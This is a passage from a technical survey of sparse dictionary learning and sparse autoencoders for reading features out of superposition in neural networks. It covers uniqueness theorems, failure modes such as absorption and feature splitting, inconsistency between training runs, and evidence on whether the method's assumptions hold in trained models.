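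This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, with connections much like the random ones that Hänni and colleagues proposed. But the network has only one hidden layer and was trained on a simple task, and the result depends on the loss. Under squared error, the network dropped half of the functions, although Elhage and colleagues' autoencoders learned to store features in superposition under the same loss.

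## Learning the feature directions from activations

The decoders compared so far all assume that Φ is known. In a trained network, researchers observe only the activation vectors, so they must estimate the feature directions and the feature values together. Engineers call this dictionary learning, and Olshausen and Field's algorithm for image patches was an early example. This raises the questions of whether the activation vectors determine the directions at all and whether a practical method can find them.

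### When the data determine the dictionary

Some ambiguity always remains, because h stays the same if we swap two columns of Φ and the matching entries of every x, double a direction and halve its coefficient, or reverse the sign of both. A dictionary is therefore called unique if every alternative differs from it only in the order and scale, including sign, of its columns.

In the simplest case, only one feature is active at a time. Every activation vector then lies along the direction of its active feature, so one example of each feature is enough to find all the directions. When two features are active, the vector lies in the plane spanned by their directions. For example, vectors with features 1 and 2 active lie in the plane of φ₁ and φ₂, vectors with features 1 and 3 active lie in the plane of φ₁ and φ₃, and the two planes meet in the line along φ₁. The feature directions can therefore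 be found by identifying the planes that contain many data points and taking the lines where they meet.

An early theorem by Michal Aharon and colleagues (2006) turns this idea into conditions. As Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, list them, any 2k feature directions must be linearly independent, and the samples must meet four requirements:

- every sample has exactly k active features;
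- every possible set of k features occurs in at least k + 1 samples;
- any k + 1 samples with the same active set span k dimensions;
- any k + 1 samples with different active sets span k + 1 dimensions.

The theorem also assumed that the rival dictionary and its codes meet similar conditions, which nobody can check in advance. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed this assumption. Suppose another dictionary also describes every sample with at most k active entries. If enough samples share one active set in the original code, at least k of them must also share a set in the new code, because the number of possible sets is limited. These k samples span a k-dimensional space, so the directions in each of the two sets must span that same space. Intersecting such spaces, as with the planes above, recovers the individual directions.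 Any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes therefore recovers the original dictionary.

### How much data the theorems require

The number of possible active sets, T = n!/(k!(n − k)!), makes the sample sizes enormous. The table gives the sufficient sample size for a small problem and for one with 4,096 features.

| Theorem | Samples | n = 16, k = 3 | n = 4,096, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
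| Hillar and Sommer, random values, one given Φ | (k + 1)T | 2,240 | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for every suitable Φ | kT² | 940,800 | 2.5 × 10⁷⁰ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, noise allowed | n(k − 1)T + n | 17,936 | 2 × 10³⁹ |

The last row comes from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016). Its theorem is closer to practice in two ways. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to it. The data also need not contain every active set. For example, if the n features are arranged in a circle, the n sets of k adjacent features are enough.

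Their theorem also covers the case where the number of features is unknown and the learner allows too many directions. In the circular arrangement with 16 features and three active at a time, a learner that allows 17 directions is guaranteed to recover at least 14 of the true ones. With 23 directions the guarantee falls to two, and with 24 there is no guarantee. Recovery may be much better than the proof guarantees, but interpretability researchers usually choose large dictionaries because they don't know the number of features.

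All these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Gleichman and Eldar report that far fewer samples work in practice, and suggest that the number should grow at least in proportion to the length of the signals. The theorems also describe a perfect solution without showing how to find one, which is a harder problem. Hillar and Sommer point out that dictionary-learning algorithms usually solve non-convex problems, for which convergence is difficult to prove.

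### What compression hides for good

Blind compressed sensing aims to recover more than dictionary learning does. An instrument records Ay, where the signal y = Ps is sparse in an unknown basis P, and the task is to recover y itself. Gleichman and Eldar prove that this problem has no unique solution, however many signals there are and however sparse they are, unless there are as many measurements as signal entries. As in adaptive compressed sensing, the cause is the null space of A, because reversing the part of each basis pattern that A maps to zero leaves the measurements unchanged. Suppose that an image has two pixels and the instrument records only the first. The basis patterns (1, 1) and (1, 2) then produce the same measurements as (1, −1) and (1, −2), so a measurement of 1 produced by the first pattern fits both the image (1, 1) and the image (1, −1). Recovery becomes possible with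 a further constraint, for example that P is one of a known list of bases or is itself sparse in a known dictionary.

This matters less for interpretability than it may seem, because researchers want the directions in activation space, which correspond to the product AP, and dictionary learning can recover AP.

### Word vectors

Researchers applied these methods to language long before large language models existed. A word vector is a list of perhaps 300 numbers that summarises which other words tend to occur near a word. Its individual entries usually mean little. Researchers measure this with a word intrusion task, in which people see several words with high values for one entry and one word with a low value, and try to pick the odd one out.

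Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared a form of sparse coding with non-negative coefficients against singular value decomposition (SVD), a method related to PCA. Klindt and colleagues report that precision in the word intrusion task was 46.33% with SVD and 92.33% with the sparse code. Both kinds of vector predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. The sparse code therefore gave axes that people could interpret, without adding much information that these tasks could detect.

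Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to existing word vectors, such as GloVe. Annotators' accuracy in the intrusion task rose from 57% to 71%, and their agreement with one another from 70% to 77%. Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues improved on these results with an autoencoder that keeps only the k most active entries.

Work on ambiguous words connected more directly to superposition. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the garment and the drawn match, and that sparse coding can separate them. The vector combines the senses because they share one spelling in the training text. This differs from a scene with several objects because a word is usually used in only one sense at a time, but both cases have the form h = Φx.

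In a transformer, the vector for a word depends on the sentence it appears in. Zeyu Yun and colleagues (2021) learned one dictionary for all layers of BERT, a language model from Google. They found that different meanings of a word separated more clearly in later layers, and that some directions responded to repeated patterns in the text. Their evidence came mostly from inspecting examples. Like an intrusion task, this cannot show that the network uses a direction.

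### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector, which is slow for billions of them. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single layer of units that learns to guess the answer. Let E be a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b a list of biases, c a fixed vector and Φ̂ the learned dictionary. The autoencoder calculates

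x̂ = ReLU(E(h − c) + b) and ĥ = Φ̂x̂ + c,

and training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ‖x̂‖₁.

One step of training goes as follows:

1. Subtract c, which comes to represent a typical activation vector.
2. Multiply by E, add the biases and apply the ReLU. Most entries of x̂ should now be zero.
3. Add up the active columns of Φ̂, each multiplied by its entry in x̂, and add c back.
4. Compute L and change E, b, c and Φ̂ slightly in the direction that lowers it.
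5. Rescale the columns of Φ̂ to length 1, for the same reason as in Olshausen and Field's algorithm.

This autoencoder expands few units into many dictionary entries, whereas the one in Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses many known features into few units. This autoencoder also has separate weights for its encoder and decoder.

In a small example, the three colour directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are both the rows of E and the columns of Φ̂. Every bias is −0.1, c = 0 and λ = 0.2. Pure red is h = (1, 0), and its dot products with the rows of E are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding the biases and applying the ReLU gives x̂ = (0.9, 0, 0). The last row of the table shows the code that minimises L for red and green with this dictionary.

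| Input | x̂ | ĥ | Squared error | Penalty | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Red and green | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.35) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Red and green, best code | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.4, 0.69) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The autoencoder finds the best possible code for red alone, including the usual shrinkage. For the mixture, it identifies the right colours but makes both much too weak.

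### From artificial data to millions of features

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture tested the method on artificial activation vectors, for which they knew the true feature directions. They used twice as many directions as the vectors had dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To measure recovery, they took the cosine between each true direction and the most similar learned direction, then averaged these values. Somewhat to their surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when λ was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten.

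It also did so with dictionaries up to about eight times too large. However, this measure ignores learned directions that match nothing. A dictionary eight times too large could score well even if seven eighths of its entries matched no real feature, and on a real network nobody could tell which entries to trust. Conjecture's researchers also found that when λ was too small, the reconstruction was good but the directions were wrong, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the dictionary is right. Their results on a small language model differed enough from those on artificial data that the researchers called for further experiments.

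Two papers in 2023 reported success on language models. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that the learned directions were more interpretable than those of alternative methods, as judged by an automated procedure. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 entries in detail. Most of its features seemed interpretable, and some had specific effects on the model's output although no single neuron corresponded to them. These effects were an independent check because training had used only the activations.

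If 12 of 4,096 features were active at once, the uniqueness theorems would require about 10²⁶ times as many samples as the eight billion used here. Their guarantees therefore neither support nor count against this dictionary.

The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had first tried to avoid superposition by training networks with very sparse activity. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron detects only A, three tokens are equally likely whenever A is absent, and the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects A or B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so learning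 a dictionary after training looked more promising.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million entries, on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They reported abstract features that responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, as well as features related to deception, bias and dangerous content. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. They replaced the penalty with a rule that fixes the number of active features at k by keeping the k largest entries of x̂ and setting the rest to zero. They found that the error fell in a regular way as dictionaries grew.

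Sparse autoencoders remain hard to evaluate, even at large scale. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for an ordinary network, and found none that satisfied them. Interpretability scores are not enough, because very different methods can score well on them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites a comparison on vision models in which sparse autoencoders scored lower than K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and so allows only one active entry at a time.

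### The gap between a one-step encoder and the best code

No choice of weights and bias makes the encoder in the colour example right for every input, so the weak mixture is not simply the result of badly chosen weights. Suppose that at most two colours are present and that amounts are never negative, so that each h has exactly one x. The encoder's red unit should return 1 for red alone, at (1, 0), for red with green, at (0.5, 0.87), and for red with blue, at (0.5, −0.87). Where a ReLU unit is active, its output is a weighted sum plus a bias. The three points do not lie on one line, so the only such function that equals 1 at all of them is the constant 1. But a unit with that output would also return 1 for green alone, when it should return 0.

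O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if two or more features can be active and there are fewer units than features, an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every k-sparse x, even when the directions allow perfect recovery in principle. This is because the dot products that enter the nonlinearity vary in only m dimensions, too few for it to restore all n values. They call the difference between the encoder's code and the best code the amortisation gap. The theorem does not give the size of the gap, and a particular network might rarely produce the inputs on which the encoder fails.

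To measure the gap, they separated the encoder from the dictionary. They compared four methods on artificial data, most of it with 16 features, eight units and three active features: the standard encoder, an encoder with several layers, full sparse coding, and a method that keeps the autoencoder's dictionary but searches for the best code for each input. The more powerful methods found considerably more accurate codes with little extra computation. In GPT-2, an encoder with more layers also gave more interpretable features. The encoder can therefore pick the wrong active features even when the dictionary is right, and searching for the code afterwards would correct this. An inaccurate encoder may also distort the dictionary during training, which a later search cannot undo.

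Bricken and colleagues chose the weak encoder partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a more powerful, iterative method might find features that the network itself cannot read. An MLP layer resembles the one-step encoder, so the encoder should find roughly the features that such a layer can use. This argument is reasonable for the next layer but weaker for the whole network, which might decode features over several layers. Even if the encoder finds the features that the network can read, the values it assigns them may be inaccurate.

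### Sparser dictionaries with the wrong directions

Better inference would not help if the objective preferred the wrong directions. Suppose a layer represents the features "animal" and "elephant", each with value 0 or 1, along orthogonal directions φ₁ and φ₂. Every elephant is an animal, so the only nonzero activation vectors are φ₁, for other animals, and φ₁ + φ₂, for elephants. A dictionary containing φ₁ and ψ = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 can describe an elephant with ψ alone, while a dictionary containing φ₁ and φ₂ needs both entries.

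| Dictionary | Active entries for an elephant | Sum of exact coefficients | Smallest L for λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₂ | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| φ₁ and ψ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries handle other animals equally well, so training favors the second. The entry that seems to mean "animal" then does not activate for elephants. Interpretability researchers call this absorption, because the more specific entry has absorbed the general one. Someone who used the "animal" entry as a detector would see no sign of this exception until the input included an elephant.

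The example breaks the conditions of the uniqueness theorems in two ways. "Elephant" never occurs without "animal", and because the feature values never vary, all elephants have the same activation vector and span one dimension instead of two. On/off features always have this second problem. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm would help.

A larger dictionary allows other solutions. The 16 objects in the earlier example combine four colours with four shapes, and the eight properties have orthogonal directions. A dictionary of eight entries describes each object with two active entries. With 16 entries, each object can have its own, which lowers L from 0.38 to 0.27 by the same calculation. Entries for "red triangle", "red square" and so on then replace the entry for "red". This is feature splitting, in which one entry of a small dictionary becomes several more specific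 entries in a larger one. Here the code for objects changes from distributed to local under the same objective, only because the researcher allowed more entries.

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for language models by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others could only replace similar entries that it already had. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. Many of these directions were combinations of others. The one for "Einstein", for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the entries of large ones are often not elementary. Increasing the dictionary size until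 the features look right therefore does not lead to a single definitive list of features.

Both lists may still be useful. A researcher tracing how a model answers questions about Einstein may prefer the single entry, while one studying nationality may prefer the components. But we can't tell from the size of the dictionary how many features the layer has.

### Different runs, different features

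Conjecture's researchers proposed several tests for real networks, including comparing separately trained dictionaries. They reasoned that two good dictionaries should agree, because there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the features they learned. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared between runs. They found similar disagreement in other models and layers. Autoencoders that keep the k largest entries varied more between runs than those with the absolute-value penalty.

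This is strong evidence that a single trained dictionary is not the layer's unique list of features, but it doesn't show that the features are arbitrary. Suppose a layer had 437,000 equally useful features and each run found a random 131,000 of them. Any two runs would share about 30% of their features, even though every feature was real. If this explanation is right, larger dictionaries should agree more, although feature splitting could make them agree less. Runs may also differ because the training problem is non-convex, so training can stop at different solutions that are almost equally good.

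Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the learned features are correct. In the elephant example, every run that minimised L would learn φ₁ and ψ, and so would be wrong in the same way. Bricken and colleagues observed that similar features appear in different models, and they take this as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models, but the similarity could also come from shared data and a shared objective.

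### Conditions for provable recovery

Researchers have recently studied when a sparse autoencoder, as opposed to an ideal learner, finds the true directions. Shi and colleagues describe both successes and failures. Cui and colleagues (2025) solved simplified autoencoders exactly and found that the best solutions match the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. The elephant example shows one reason for these conditions, which is that the penalty rewards merging features only when they are active together.

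Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed a family of methods that includes transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They showed that different dictionaries can satisfy the objective equally well, and explained how absorption arises and why some entries are dead, meaning never active. Methods that share this objective are likely to have the same weaknesses, whatever they reconstruct.

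Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a modified sparse autoencoder recovers the features if the activation vectors follow a particular statistical model, so recovery with an autoencoder is possible in principle. Applying this result to a language model would require evidence that its activations meet the assumptions, or that small violations do little harm, and interpretable labels on the learned features are not evidence for either.

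Feature directions may be easier to learn when the algorithm can choose the inputs. Liu (2026) considers a function of the form σ₁(v₁·x) + σ₂(v₂·x) + …, where x here is the input and both the directions vᵢ and the response functions σᵢ are unknown. Under suitable conditions, an algorithm that chooses inputs and observes noisy outputs can recover the directions, even if there are more of them than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder receives only the activation vectors that ordinary text produces. But researchers who have the network can also choose its inputs or change its activations directly, so they could look for cases that separate features that normally occur together.

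## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

Most of the six assumptions behind reading features out of superposition hold by design in toy models. In a trained network, each has to be tested, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Tests of additivity

The image-addition test by Klindt and colleagues, described earlier with an elephant and a pink ball, bears directly on the first premise, h ≈ Φx. They got a similar result with photographs of a dog and a cat. They also found that the vector for an elephant, plus the vector for a pink ball, minus the vector for a plain ball, resembled the vector for a pink elephant. So "pink" seems to add roughly the same pattern to an elephant as to a ball, at least in this one example.

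The main result, from only ten examples, is that the sum of two single-object vectors resembles the vector for the combined image more than the two vectors resemble each other. The similarity between the two vectors is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose that every activation vector is the sum of a length-1 component shared by all images and a length-1 component unique to the image, with all these components orthogonal. The two single-object vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. Their sum has a cosine of 2/√12, or about 0.58, with the vector for the combined image, even though that image shares with its parts only what all images share. The sum beats the baseline because adding the vectors strengthens the shared component relative to the unique ones.

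This is probably not the whole explanation, since raw pixels also have a shared component but did not show the effect. Subtracting the average activation vector before the comparison would be a better test.

Even if features add, the sum may not contain every feature the network uses. Suppose the vector for an elephant is the sum of directions for "grey", "large" and "has a trunk". A probe may be able to read "elephant" from this vector, and later layers may use it. But if "elephant" were another term in the sum, its attributes would count twice. The features that can be read from h can therefore outnumber the terms in h = Φx.

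### Features with several dimensions

Some features need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), grouped similar entries in dictionaries for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and examined the activation vectors reconstructed from each group alone. The days of the week formed a circle in the right order, and so did the months. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation vector to another position on the circle changed the answers accordingly, so the models use the circle to answer these questions.

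If day d lies on a circle at an angle of 360° × d/7, "two days later" is a rotation of about 103° from any starting day. A dictionary with seven directions, one per day, would reconstruct all seven points perfectly with one active entry each. But it would represent the days as seven separate features and omit their order, which the rotation depends on.

Continuous quantities cause a further problem. If a quantity can lie anywhere on a circle and a dictionary approximates it using one of N evenly spaced directions at a time, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/N) of the squared length. This is about 15% for eight directions and 1% for 32. Adding directions always reduces this error, so there is no correct number of them, and larger dictionaries will keep splitting the circle into finer pieces.

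*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break text into lines of a fixed width, the model must track how many characters are already on the current line. The activation vectors for different counts lie along a curve that bends through about six dimensions. Individual dictionary entries respond to overlapping ranges of counts, as in coarse coding. Attention heads rotate this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width. One can describe the same calculation with many dictionary entries, but the geometric description is much shorter.

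Chris Olah has responded to such findings by arguing that features in a linear representation must add and scale, but can each have more than one dimension. On this view, h is a sum of a few vectors, each from its own small subspace. This is a good defence of additivity, and compressed sensing has guarantees for coefficients that are active in groups. But a standard sparse autoencoder does not identify which entries belong together, so someone has to find the circle or curve afterwards.

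### What dictionaries leave out

The second premise is that few features are active at once. The number of active entries in a dictionary is weak evidence for this, because researchers either fix that number or control it through a sparsity penalty. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in 2025 that setting this number wrongly leads to incorrect features.

A sparse dictionary's reconstruction error is more informative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 73,728 entries, about 160 of them active per token. These dictionaries explained 85% of the variance, and those for a layer of Llama 3 8B explained about 81%. By the phase-transition formula, basis pursuit could usually recover about 330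 active features in a layer like the one in Gemma, so it would usually recover 160 if the dictionary were correct and its directions behaved like random ones.

The missing 15% to 20% of the variance can matter more than its size suggests. When Leo Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Explained variance also gives rare features almost no weight. If a feature is active on only one token in a million, and its squared length there matches that of a typical activation vector, it accounts for about a millionth of the total. A dictionary could miss thousands of such features and still explain nearly all the variance.

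In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues studied the error, the part of the activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear map from the activation vector predicted about half of the error vector, so the error is not just random noise. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that increasing dictionary size alone will not remove the error.

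The error does fall as dictionaries grow, and even an incomplete dictionary may contain correct features, so it can help show that a network represents something. It is less useful for showing that a network does not represent something, such as an intention to deceive, because the missing feature could be in the part the dictionary leaves unexplained.

### Superposition and the scaling of loss

The most ambitious evidence for superposition itself comes from scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features and different degrees of superposition. Models with weak superposition represented only the most common features, and how their loss fell with width, m, depended on how common the remaining features were.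 Models with strong superposition represented features along many overlapping directions. Their loss was lower and fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

The overlap between directions explains this result. Interference from k active features with random signs is typically about √(k/m), so doubling the width m halves the squared interference.

Shi and colleagues report that in trained language models, the part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of this part, which is fairly close to the 50% that the theory predicts, but other mechanisms could produce the same agreement.

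Suppose a network represents the m most common features without overlap and drops the rest, and the ith most common feature contributes to the loss in proportion to 1/i². The loss from the dropped features is then the sum of 1/i² over all i above m, which is also about 1/m. With an exponent of 1.91 instead of 2, the loss would fall as m to the power −0.91, matching the observed exponent exactly. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how common the features are, which nobody knows for language models.

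The fit also depends on an estimate of the loss that would remain however wide the model was. Suppose the loss exceeds this limit by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at three widths, each double the last. If the limit is estimated 0.05 too low, the excess appears to be 1.05, 0.55 and 0.30, and the average exponent falls from 1 to about 0.90. Wider models usually also have more layers and more training data, so their lower loss need not come from width.

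Liu, Liu and Gore also measured the directions that open language models use for output tokens, and found that the overlaps between them shrink roughly as the theory predicts. This is more direct evidence about geometry, but some overlap was inevitable because a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. The measurement also does not show that the hidden layers store other features in the same way. An experiment that changed the overlaps while keeping the width and the training data fixed would test the mechanism better.

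### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A dictionary of interpretable features might reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, drawing new noise each time a token occurred.

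For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 dictionary entries. A language model wrote a description of what activates each entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated that entry. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably worse. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks, but in a one-layer model.

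A dictionary learned from a random network can have interpretable entries because the network preserves sparse structure in its input. As with random wiring between brain areas, multiplying by a random matrix changes the directions but not the sparse list x. The dictionary can then recover features such as "this token is *cat*", even though training the network did not create them. Heap and colleagues also found that the outputs of a small random network with a ReLU were fairly easy to describe sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. So a good sparse reconstruction does not prove that the input has sparse features.

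Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained from random networks, the entropy of each entry's activity over different tokens. An entry that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that dictionaries for trained networks find nothing beyond what random networks contain. Their result is strong evidence against using average interpretability scores to show that a network has learned a feature.

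### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the dictionary random. They began with artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which an average of 20 were active. When all features were equally common, the type of autoencoder that keeps exactly the k largest entries for every vector recovered 99.9% of the feature directions. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

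When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But the first type recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features in this data account for about 59% of all occurrences, so a dictionary that contains only these can explain more than half of the variance.

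This test is harder than it appears, because the data had 20 active features and the phase-transition formula puts the limit of basis pursuit at about 14 for 3,200 features and 100 units. Even a researcher who knew every direction could not usually have recovered the features of a given vector exactly. Relative to its width, the artificial layer had about three times as many active features as the dictionaries for Gemma allow. Still, one type succeeded, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, at least when all features were equally common.

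On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with three restricted kinds. In the first, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the second, the decoder directions were random and fixed, and only the rest of the autoencoder learned. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Detection" is the accuracy with which a single dictionary entry identifies a property such as the language of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing the entries alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

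| Dictionary | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of entries were also about as accurate for the dictionary close to its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They add that they are criticizing the evaluations, not rejecting sparse autoencoders.

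The conclusion is right about the measures, but a dictionary whose directions stay close to their random starts can still learn a good deal about the true features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is any direction of length 1 orthogonal to r. Its cosine with t is then 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

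The dictionaries with fixed random directions are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The editing score averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. The fully trained dictionary scores 0.22 above that baseline, while the one with a fixed random decoder scores only 0.05 above it. Across all the layers and models tested, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

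In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He checked how much each score varies across repeated tests of the same autoencoder, whether it agrees with the truth on artificial data, and whether it can distinguish stages of training. Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks, and he recommends abandoning them. Even the most reliable test, which detects concepts from a few entries, was poor at separating variants of the same design. Small differences between published scores are therefore poor evidence that one dictionary is better than another.

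### People compare neurons and dictionary elements

Automated scores substitute for human judgement, which researchers can also test directly. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people to compare neurons with dictionary elements in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each person saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or an element and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

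In the first experiment, people could often answer from the subject of the images alone, for example by noticing that the contrasting images showed monkeys. The researchers therefore chose contrasting images with similar subjects for the other two experiments, but found on inspection that this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original method | 78.8% | 83.5% |
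| ResNet50, similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The differences are statistically significant in all three experiments. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, accuracies of 76.2% and 85.1% mean they recognised it in about 52% and 70% of trials. Dictionary elements became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. The elements also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the matching neurons did.

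This is good evidence that a suitable dictionary is easier for people to interpret than neurons are, but the experiment did not test overcomplete sparse dictionaries. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activate it most, learned only ten elements from the layer's activity on those images, and chose the element that was most often the strongest. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires both the directions and their coefficients to be non-negative. A dictionary learned from all images might do better or worse.

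A method can find directions that are more interpretable than neurons even when a network has no superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, which are orthogonal, were more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet. Any method that undoes a rotation of the features away from the neurons could have this advantage.

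The same caution applies to the comparison of the two classifiers. Colin and colleagues measured how closely the elements align with single neurons, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a single neuron. ResNet50 scored 0.40 and VGG16 scored 0.45, and they first described the difference as greater superposition in ResNet50. But two orthogonal features rotated by 45° from the axes of a two-neuron layer would score 0 without any superposition. In the abstract of the journal version, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) more carefully call the result consistent with "potentially more superposed representations".

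In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where in a new image a sparse autoencoder feature would be active. Features from networks trained without labels, and from large general-purpose vision models, were consistently harder to predict than those from networks trained with labels. The interpretability of a dictionary therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

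### Comparisons with simple probes

If dictionary entries correspond to the features that matter, they should help with classification. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing classifiers built on dictionary entries with probes trained directly on the activation vectors, across 113 tasks. They chose conditions in which a good list of features ought to help, including few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The dictionary-based classifiers did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each task gave no consistent improvement.

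Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe on the activation vectors worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes on a few dictionary entries did worse, especially on the new kinds of requests. Training the dictionary on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

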